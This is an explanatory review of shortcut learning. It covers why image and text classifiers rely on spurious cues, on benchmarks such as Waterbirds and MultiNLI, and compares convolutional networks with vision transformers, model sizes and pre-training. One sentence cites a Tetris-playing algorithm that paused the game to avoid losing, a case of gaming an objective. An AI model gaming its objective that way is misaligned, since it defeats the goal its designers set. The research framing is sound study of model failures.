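# Whether spurious-feature failures in image classifiers also occur in other architectures, in language tasks and in multimodal models

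## What is a spurious-feature failure, and why might it occur outside images?

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs that researchers use to test whether an image classifier recognises the bird or merely the scenery around it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of an existing photo collection and pasting each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to sort the pictures into waterbirds and landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 1,057 show a waterbird on water and only 56 show a waterbird on land, while 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds appear on land. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these pictures correctly.

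When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on the set, it averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Random guessing between the two labels would average 50%. This is a spurious-feature failure, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in training and makes errors when the cue is missing or misleading.

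The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the label, such as the bird in Waterbirds. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works on most training examples. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are *minority groups*, small groups in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. *Group labels* identify the group each example belongs to. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

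*Standard training*, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. The 56 waterbirds on land carry only 1.2% of the weight in that average. The network still reached 100% training accuracy in all four groups, but what it learned carried over only partly to new pictures from the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was even lower, at 6.7%. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, got a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% from standard training of the same type of network. The size of the failure thus depends a good deal on how the network is trained, and so does the improvement that any fix shows over standard training.

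### The models and the four benchmarks

The network in these experiments was a ResNet-50. *ResNets* are a widely used family of convolutional networks, which build up their features from small local patches of the image. A *vision transformer* (ViT) divides the image into patches and relates them all through attention, which updates each patch's representation with a weighted mixture of the others. *BERT-type models*, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are transformers that use attention to encode sentences, and researchers adapt them to classify text.

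Researchers almost always *pre-train* such models on a large general dataset, then *fine-tune* them on the task's own data. Izmailov and colleagues, for example, used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a BERT model pre-trained on books and English Wikipedia. Pre-training therefore gives a model some ability to recognise the core feature before it is fine-tuned on a benchmark.

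Besides Waterbirds, three benchmarks recur in this literature. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, since 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. MultiNLI is a dataset for *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether a first sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open a second one. Crowd workers supplied the training sentences, and negation words are much more common in the contradictions. In the benchmark version, the spurious feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. CivilComments is a dataset of comments labeled as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is a mention of one of eight identity categories (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religions). These mentions are more common in toxic comments than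 in neutral ones.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land: 56 |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | blond men: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | entailment with negation: 1,521 |
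| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 269,038 | toxic without a mention: 12,731 |

The CivilComments figures come from Izmailov and colleagues, who combine the dataset's eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. The dataset is part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the eight identities separate and uses 148,304 training comments, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

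Sagawa and colleagues found that a model with standard training reached 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA but 41.1% on the worst group. For their BERT model on MultiNLI, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. Something like the Waterbirds failure therefore also appears in text, though the gap is about 17 points, against 37 on Waterbirds and 54 on CelebA. These gaps are hard to compare, because the researchers set the correlation themselves only in Waterbirds, and the text cues differ from the image cues both statistically and in kind.

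### A worked example with two cues

One reason a classifier might use the background, even though the bird determines the label, is that the background can be the more accurate cue. Suppose that the two kinds of bird are equally common and that the background agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. The classifier has to identify the bird from an image in which it may be tiny, blurred or half hidden. Suppose that it would be right 90% of the time using the bird alone, and that the two cues err independently of each other given the label.

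The best possible classifier combines the cues by Bayes' rule. Yang and colleagues write the result as a product of a term for the core feature, a term for the spurious attribute and a term for how common the label is. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, and each cue adds a fixed weight to the log-odds of the label it points to:

weight = ln( r / (1 − r) ), where r is the share of cases in which the cue is right.

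The background's weight is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and the bird's is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, so the background outweighs the bird whenever the two disagree.

Among 10,000 pictures, the background is right and the reading of the bird is wrong in 950, and the reverse is true in 450. A classifier that gets the most pictures right therefore follows the background in all 1,400 conflicts. It correctly classifies every picture where bird and background match, and misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. No other rule that uses these two readings has a higher average accuracy, so the failure is not due to faulty optimisation.

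One fix is to balance the groups, so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The background then agrees with the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and the classifier relies on the bird. Accuracy becomes 90% in every group. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, would produce the same rule here. If the test pictures have the original mix, average accuracy is five points lower than it was before balancing.

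The failure can also be cured without changing the data. If the network reads the bird correctly 98% of the time instead of 90%, perhaps because it had better pre-training or the photographs are sharper, the bird's weight rises to ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89. This exceeds the background's weight of 2.94, so the classifier now follows the bird whenever the two cues conflict, and its accuracy is 98% in all four groups. The background keeps its old weight but now affects only the classifier's confidence, not its answers. The classifier assigns its answer a probability of 99.9% when the cues agree and 72% when they conflict.

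The real Waterbirds set has 3,682 landbirds and only 1,113 waterbirds, which adds 1.20 in favor of "landbird" for every picture. With the original reliabilities, this is enough to correct the label for landbirds on water, where the background outweighs the bird by only 0.75, but it pushes waterbirds on land further toward the wrong label. *Class balancing*, which makes every label equally frequent in training without using group labels, removes the 1.20 but leaves the background's 2.94 unchanged.

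The same arithmetic applies if the spurious cue is a negation word instead of an image background, and the core feature is the meaning of two sentences instead of a bird. The argument requires only a training objective that averages over examples and a cue that is more reliable in the training data than the model's detection of the core feature. The failure should therefore also be possible in text, audio, or a mixture of text and images. It should also disappear wherever a model detects the core feature well enough, so if this explanation were complete, better models would stop having the problem.

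### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives the best rule, but a network learns its rule by gradient descent, adjusting its weights step by step to lower the loss. Some features are much easier to learn this way than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. The two-cue example accounts only for predictivity. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, linear models stayed fairly close to the statistically optimal mix of two features. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bias networks towards the more available feature, and greater depth increased the bias. When the difference in availability was large enough, the networks relied on the more available feature even though it was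 less predictive.

An older name for much the same tendency is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple decision rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature alone allows. If the two classes lie on either side of a point, the boundary needs one piece. If they alternate in five bands, it needs four. The researchers built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, and trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on them. They then tested which features the networks used by shuffling a feature's values across examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the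 complex ones at once.

The same happened with pictures. In one dataset, each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to rely on.

In the worked example, making the core feature more reliable fixed the failure, but this does not necessarily work in a trained network. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% reliable and left the complex features at 100%. Under the log-odds rule, a perfect cue should always override an imperfect one. But the trained networks relied entirely on the simple feature and reached test accuracies of about 95%, and an extensive search over training settings did not help. The same networks reached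 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature. Greater reliability would help only if the network learned the core feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze mathematically how one such case develops during training. The label is the exclusive-or of two input coordinates, so neither coordinate predicts it alone and the network has to combine them. The spurious feature is a third coordinate that usually matches the label. Very early in training, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious coordinate takes the same sign as that unit's effect on the output, then grows exponentially. The network soon confidently classifies the majority examples, where the spurious coordinate matches the label, and learning slows before it has made progress on the exclusive-or. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy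 tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, where the spurious coordinate doesn't match, even with roughly enough training examples to learn the exclusive-or alone. The proof covers a two-layer network and a correlation that becomes almost perfect as the dimension grows. For a correlation of fixed strength, preliminary evidence is more hopeful and suggests that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or but also keeps the spurious feature.

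The slowdown in that second phase is an instance of *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, in *Gradient Starvation*. Under this loss, each training example changes the network's weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. An example that one feature already classifies well barely changes the weights, so it does little to help the network learn a second feature. Gradient starvation therefore explains why a network may never properly learn another feature after the one that simplicity bias leads it to learn first.

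In the worked example, every picture pulls with a strength of 0.5 before training. If the network then learns the background, at its proper weight of 2.94, but nothing about the bird, pictures with a matching background pull with a strength of 0.05 and the others with 0.95. The total pull towards learning the bird drops to about a fifth of what it was, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of pictures in the minority groups. A network large enough to memorise those pictures by their individual details can lose that half as well, which may be part of what happened with the 56 waterbirds on land.

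Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for a very wide network, simplified so that its output is linear in its weights. When two features interact, strengthening the stronger one makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability. The objection is fair, and the mixing makes the theorem harder to compare with the log-odds calculation. More persuasive evidence comes from an intervention to restore the lost gradient, which should help if that loss is the cause. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on the size of the weights with one on the size of the network's outputs, to keep the network from becoming so confident that an example's gradient vanishes. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The training loss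 used no group labels, but the result required four separately tuned settings.

They also retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that follows the arrows gets every move in the book right, so it has no errors left to learn from, even though the games are still on the page. They think the problem is less that the network learns the arrows than that it never learns chess.

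The strength of these effects depends on the set-up, especially the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor that uses a fixed number of bits to describe its rule, plus some bits per example for whatever the rule fails to predict. A shortcut takes few bits to describe but adds a little to the total with every example. Suppose, for illustration, that the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example. The compressor would switch to the core rule at 100,000 examples. In tests with coloured digits, real networks changed features as the theory predicted. The number of bits needed to describe a rule depends on what the network has already learned, so pre-training should make the switch happen with fewer examples. More data does not always help, because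 past a certain point the theory predicts another switch, to complex cues that again fail in new settings.

Simplicity bias also depends on the training algorithm, and alternatives to the common ones can weaken it. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than a newer optimiser called Muon when a planted spurious pixel was faint, but worse when the pixel was bright. Muon learns the pixel and the digit in the picture at the same time, which helps only when the pixel would otherwise dominate.

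This second half of the explanation may not carry over to text as readily as the arithmetic did. One source of availability in images is size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and found that it relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, but a negation word is only one word in a sentence, and text has no obvious counterpart to pixel area. However, checking for a single word is about as simple a rule as a text model could learn, while the meaning of two sentences depends on how all their words combine.

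The limited evidence suggests that the simplicity bias carries over to some extent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), which traces the bias largely to the choice of activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, cites work that also finds it in transformers and language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports earlier experiments on small logical functions in which transformers had such an extreme simplicity bias that they failed to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets. For language models, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes something close to starvation. The loss drops as soon as the model captures a familiar phrase, a sentence template or a topic, even if it has learned nothing of the reasoning behind the text. However, theory and experiments on logical functions are only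 indirect evidence about models trained on language datasets such as MultiNLI.

### One account for many fields

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of one condition, which they called *shortcut learning*. Their examples come from several domains. An image network recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. BERT, a language model, picked the right line of argument more often than chance by relying on the word "not". An algorithm trained to play Tetris paused the game to avoid losing.

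"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" attributes shortcuts to data in which an unintended feature predicts the class, and to training in which any feature that separates the classes will do. A toy experiment in the paper illustrates both causes. A small fully connected network learned to distinguish stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network had learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

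In a footnote to that experiment, the researchers remark that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it largely indifferent to position. The same data would therefore lead to the shortcut in one architecture but not the other. They say the outcome depends on the combination of architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. Moving from ResNets to vision transformers, or from photographs to sentences, changes at least one of these and often several. In audio, too, the presence of a spurious cue in the data does not guarantee that a classifier will use it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five different spurious cues in audio data. The classifiers took up the planted cue in four of the five cases, but not in every model.

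In a perspective article, Geirhos and colleagues collected cases from studies that used quite different tests. In each case, models did well on familiar data and badly on altered data. This shared pattern supports the hypothesis that the failures have a common cause, but doesn't establish it. The hypothesis contains three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

One claim is that the failure also occurs in other architectures and tasks, with the same fall in worst-group accuracy. Anyone with a group-labelled test set can check this.

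It is harder to establish whether the cause transfers, because a model can score low on a group for other reasons. *WILDS* gives the example of a model that counts wheat heads in photographs of fields. If it does worse in a new region, the wheat there may grow more densely and be harder to count. Similarly, if the classifier in the two-cue example uses no spurious feature, but identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time in three groups and 70% in the fourth, its worst-group accuracy is still 70%. To show that a shortcut is responsible, researchers have to change the spurious feature while holding the core feature fixed and check whether the predictions change, as Shah and colleagues did by shuffling.

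The remaining claim is that the same fix will work in the new setting. The same example shows how this could be false even when the failure figures are similar, because balancing the groups does not help a classifier that never used the background. Even when the cause is the same, a fix may depend on the details of that cause. For instance, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps a trained network's features fixed and retrains only its last layer on group-balanced data. It can work only if the network learned the core feature during standard training, but in the network that LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof describes, the core feature has barely begun to form.

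## Do vision transformers fail in the same way as convolutional networks?

The image results described so far come mostly from convolutional networks. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of a picture from its first layer, which could make shortcuts either less or more likely. Attention might let the network rely on the bird, wherever it appears, and give little weight to the background. But a transformer lacks a convolutional network's built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. It has to learn more from data, so it may more easily learn to rely on the background when trained on a small dataset such as Waterbirds.

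### An advantage that depends on pre-training

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared three sizes of ViT with three Big Transfer (BiT) ResNets, all fine-tuned on Waterbirds with standard training. Each network came in two versions, one pre-trained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and the other on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million). The ImageNet-1k transformers are called DeiT. They have the same architecture as the other ViTs, but their pre-training also used different data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

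| Network | Parameters (millions) | Worst-group accuracy after ImageNet-1k | Worst-group accuracy after ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| ViT, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| ViT, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50, triple width | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |

After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the largest transformer, ViT-B/16, reached 89.3%, against 80.5% for the best ResNet, which has more than twice as many parameters. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the same transformer architecture, now called DeiT-B, reached only 44.6%, while the widest ResNet reached 60.3% and the best one 64.9%. DeiT-B therefore failed much as a ResNet does, averaging 85.9% over all the test pictures but scoring below chance on one group.

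The same reversal appeared on CelebA, though it was much smaller. Ghosal and colleagues tested recognition of grey hair instead of the usual blond hair, again with gender as the spurious feature, since 80% of the 4,010 grey-haired people in their training data are men. ViT-B/16 reached a worst-group accuracy of about 94%, and the best ResNet reached 89.8%. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, the best transformer reached 88.0% and the best ResNet 90.9%. No network in the comparison scored below 84%, so this task hardly produces the failure and is weak evidence about blond hair, where a ResNet-50 scored 41.1%.

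### Whether the transformers use the background

To test whether the networks relied on the background, Ghosal and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto both a water and a land background, making 11,788 pairs of pictures that differ only in the background. They measured consistency as how often a network that classified one picture in a pair correctly gave the same answer for the other. The transformer DeiT-B scored 71.9%, so changing the background changed 28% of its correct answers. Transformers therefore fail for the same reason as convolutional networks, which is that they rely on the background.

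ViT-B/16 scored 93.9%, only one point more than the widest ResNet, although its worst-group accuracy was nine points higher. The gap may be smaller here partly because the measure averages over all birds, fewer than a quarter of which are waterbirds. The number of pairs also equals the number of pictures in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined, so the pairs seem to include the birds that the networks had trained on, which makes the test easier.

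A test with birdless landscapes showed a much clearer difference between the two families. A network that relies on the bird to classify a picture should be less confident when there is no bird. The researchers measured how well a confidence score distinguished the Waterbirds test pictures from these landscapes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. ViT-B/16 scored 91.0 and the widest ResNet scored 59.0.

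Ghosal and colleagues credit the attention mechanism. They traced attention through all the layers of ViT-B/16 to find which of a picture's 576 patches received the most attention from the others. In their examples, these patches lay on the bird's beak, claws and plumage, even when the picture showed a waterbird on land. They then allowed each patch to attend only to patches within a certain distance. Worst-group accuracy fell as they tightened this limit, and at the tightest setting the network failed completely on the smallest group.

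They conclude that attention across the whole picture makes the network more robust. The experiment is not strong evidence for this, because they restricted attention only at test time. A network that has learned to use distant patches will probably get worse when it suddenly loses them, whether or not using them made it robust. Training a network with local attention from the start would be a fairer test. The DeiTs also count against the conclusion, since they have the same unrestricted attention and did worse than the ResNets.

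The other explanation in the paper is that transformers with enough pre-training learn more from the few minority examples. When the researchers removed pictures of waterbirds on land from the training set, both a ViT and a ResNet got worse. The ResNet fell further, to nearly chance level once 90% of these pictures were gone.

However, some of the transformers' nine-point advantage may come from the training settings. The ResNets trained for 500 steps, while the transformers trained for 1,000 or 2,000 steps at ten times the learning rate. With 512 pictures per step, this is about 53 passes through Waterbirds for the ResNets and 107 or 214 for the transformers. The longer training could matter, because in a separate experiment a ViT's accuracy on minority examples kept rising until about the 50th pass, well after its average accuracy had levelled off. The researchers also enlarged the transformers'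 input pictures to 384 by 384 pixels and mention no such step for the ResNets.

### Larger and newer comparisons

Izmailov and colleagues checked the claim on a much larger scale by training 78 models on Waterbirds, including old convolutional networks such as AlexNet, newer ones, and several kinds of vision transformer with different pre-training. ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network without attention, was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k (roughly the same collection as ImageNet-21k) and then on ImageNet-1k. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, almost the same as ViT-B/16's 89.3%. The models with the best average accuracy generally also did better on the worst group, and the researchers saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

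They used the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for all the image models. They acknowledge that these suited some of the ViTs badly and expect that tuning would help the ViTs in particular. Their study may therefore underrate transformers, just as the earlier one may underrate ResNets. But poor tuning of the ViTs cannot explain the ConvNeXt result, which shows that a network can reach this level without attention.

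Yang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B on Waterbirds and two other image datasets. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, and NICO++ shows 60 kinds of object in various settings. These are the worst-group accuracies after standard training:

| Pre-training | Network | Waterbirds | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 59.2% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-B | 51.2% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
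| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 51.4% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B | 69.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags) | ViT-B | 82.7% | 48.7% | 50.0% |

The ResNet did better on Waterbirds and CheXpert, and the ViT did better on NICO++ after the larger pre-training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best architecture depends on the dataset and that the pre-training data matters most. Only the Waterbirds column is direct evidence about shortcuts, because Yang and colleagues classify the other two datasets as cases of rare groups, rare classes or unseen combinations rather than spurious correlation. The round figures for NICO++ suggest that its worst groups contain only a few test images.

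On Waterbirds, Ghosal and colleagues found that the transformer overtook the ResNet after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, but Yang and colleagues did not. A base-size ViT pre-trained on that collection scored 69.9% in one study and 89.3% in the other. This 19-point gap probably comes from how each team trained and selected its models, and it is about twice the advantage that Ghosal and colleagues found for transformers. Selection alone can change a score by about as much as that advantage. When Yang and colleagues chose among their training runs without using group labels, the score of the ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k dropped from 76.5% to 67.0%.

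A more recent comparison, *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025), controls for more of these details. It compared four convolutional networks with four transformers, all with 20 to 30 million parameters and pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. It searched the same range of hyperparameters for each network and averaged the results over 16 runs. The best transformer, Swin-T, reached 52.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and the best convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-T, reached 51.9%. All the scores are low partly because the study, which was mainly about privacy attacks, used a method that required training each network on only half of the data.

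Scores varied much more within each family than between the best model of each. The convolutional networks ranged from 34.4% for ResNet-50 to 51.9%, and the transformers from 43.6% to 52.1%. The transformers ViT-S and DeiT3-S have the same architecture but different pre-training recipes, and they scored 43.7% and 51.5% respectively. Swin-T, the highest-scoring model, computes attention within local windows, which is further evidence that robustness does not require every patch to attend to every other.

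Zhang and colleagues' results contradict Ghosal and colleagues' finding that transformers did much worse than convolutional networks when pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Zhang and colleagues present their result as a refutation of the claim that transformers are more robust, but Ghosal and colleagues made that claim only for large-scale pre-training. Zhang and colleagues also take the almost five-point advantage of their DeiT over the earlier one as a sign that the earlier evaluation was flawed. However, their results table lists a DeiT3, which comes from a later version of the pre-training recipe, and this may explain some of the improvement.

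The newer backbones narrow the gap between the families but do not remove the failure. Swin-T and ConvNeXtV2-T each averaged about 84% accuracy but misclassified nearly half of the images in the worst group.

Recent work also gives some evidence that fixes carry over from convolutional networks to vision transformers. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that trains the classifier on pictures with swapped backgrounds. When a ViT replaced the ResNet-50 classifier without retuning, average accuracy rose slightly and worst-group accuracy fell slightly. With no minority examples in the training data, the method still beat the next best one by 44.3 points on the worst group. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, first tested on ResNet-50 and BERT, also improved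 the worst-group accuracy of a base-size ViT with either type of ImageNet pre-training. The first result is less surprising, because a fix that changes the pictures is unlikely to depend much on the architecture.

### Whether larger networks do better

These comparisons are harder to interpret when the networks differ in size, because studies disagree about whether larger networks rely more or less on shortcuts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained a small ResNet on the blond-hair task and varied its width by a factor of 96. They weighted the minority groups more heavily so that each group counted equally in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Worst-group error rose with width and exceeded 60% for networks large enough to fit every training picture, even though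 average accuracy improved.

For Waterbirds, they instead took the features of a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18, combined them at random into between 1 and 10,000 new features, and trained a linear classifier on the result. When training put extra weight on the minority groups, the worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 random features, and was at least 42.4% for classifiers that fitted the training set perfectly. Standard training did badly on the worst group at every size.

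Their explanation is that a large network can memorise the pictures its rule gets wrong, and that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest pictures to memorise. In the two-cue example of the previous section, the background gives the wrong label for 500 of 10,000 pictures, and the network's reading of the bird gives the wrong label for 1,000. A small network cannot memorise the 500, and since they carry extra weight, it has to learn about the bird to reduce its loss. A large network can classify by the background and memorise the 500. After that, the extra weight has almost no effect, because it multiplies losses already close to zero.

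Sagawa and colleagues tested this account on synthetic data in which they controlled both the core and the spurious feature. With 90% of the examples in the majority groups, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Increasing model size no longer raised this error when they balanced the groups, replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the spurious feature sufficiently uninformative compared with the core feature.

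They also proved a version of the result for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The classifier can use the noise features to memorise individual examples, but each memorised example makes its weights larger, and training tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the data. The weights needed for memorising grow with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses a noisy core feature. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds. The theorem assumes that the majority groups make up at least 99.95% of the data, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, but the simulations suggest that such an extreme imbalance is not necessary.

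LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, reached a more favourable conclusion about model size. They fine-tuned pre-trained models in six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 to 88 million parameters), three of Swin and five of BERT. With a suitable method of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted the training set perfectly and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing the size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

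The pattern has exceptions. Even with balanced classes, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit all the training comments. On CelebA, class balancing raised the accuracy of ResNets, but larger ResNets gained no more from it than smaller ones. The suitable method also differed between datasets, so balancing the classes and using a larger model does not guarantee an improvement.

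The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. In the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, the image features come from a fixed ResNet-18, and only the classifier on top of it grows. A larger classifier can memorise more, but it receives no better information about the bird. Their CelebA networks were small and had no large-scale pre-training. By switching to a larger pre-trained network, LaBonte and colleagues increased the capacity to memorise and probably also improved the starting features.

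Better features change which rule leaves the network less to memorise. If the network in the two-cue example recognises the bird correctly 98% of the time, it has only 200 pictures left to memorise when it follows the bird, against 500 when it follows the background. The same tendency to memorise less then favours the core feature. LaBonte and colleagues suggest something similar for Waterbirds and CelebA, though they leave a full explanation to future work. Class balancing helps separately by removing the pull towards the more common label, which can otherwise hide the benefit of a better network.

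The results of Ghosal and colleagues fit this account. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, worst-group accuracy rose with model size in both families, by 18 points from the tiny to the base ViT and by 5 points from the smallest to the largest ResNet. After pre-training on ImageNet-1k, neither family improved consistently with size. However, LaBonte and colleagues found gains from size after ImageNet-1k pre-training, using newer networks and balanced classes, so size can help without a larger pre-training set.

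### Architecture or pre-training

Pre-training explains more of these differences than architecture does. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 30 to 45 points for transformers and by 12 to 20 points for ResNets. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a ViT of about the same size lowered this accuracy by 17 points with ImageNet-1k pre-training and raised it by 10 points with ImageNet-21k. If attention itself protected against shortcuts, the ViT should have done better in both cases.

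Architecture may still matter indirectly, by determining how much a network gains from pre-training. When Yang and colleagues switched from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k for pre-training, their ViT-B improved by 19 points on Waterbirds, while their ResNet-50 lost two. This would be expected if transformers have to learn from data what convolutional networks have built in. But the near tie that Zhang and colleagues found after pre-training on ImageNet-1k suggests that a good pre-training recipe can make up for much of the missing data.

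Pre-training probably helps on Waterbirds because it teaches the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. A ConvNeXt pre-trained on it had already learned bird features good enough that retraining only the last layer gave 94% worst-group accuracy. It resembles the network in the two-cue example that identifies the bird correctly 98% of the time. A high score on Waterbirds may therefore reflect bird features learned in pre-training more than general resistance to spurious features.

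Results on the blond-hair task support this reading. Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 models on this task, and the best worst-group accuracy before any correction was 51%. The model was a ResNet-101 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, not a transformer or one of the larger ConvNeXts, although a ConvNeXt had higher average accuracy. Hair colour is unlike the distinctions between most ImageNet classes, and neither a modern architecture nor a larger set of pre-training images prevented the failure.

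Even for birds, more pre-training data does not guarantee higher worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ViT-B image encoders, one pre-trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and the other on 2.3 billion. Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were 40.4% and 39.6%, compared with 51.2% for the same architecture pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Poorly matched fine-tuning settings may partly explain the lower accuracies, but a network pre-trained on billions of pictures can evidently still rely on the background when it learns to classify birds from a few thousand.

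## Which shortcuts do language models take in natural language inference?

In an NLI pair, the first sentence is the *premise* and the second is the *hypothesis*. Unlike the spurious feature in Waterbirds, which was chosen deliberately, the spurious cues in the large NLI datasets come from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. Researchers have studied these cues mainly in models fine-tuned as classifiers, not in large models that answer a prompt.

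### How crowd workers leave cues

For both MultiNLI and its predecessor, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers use a few simple tricks to write these hypotheses quickly.

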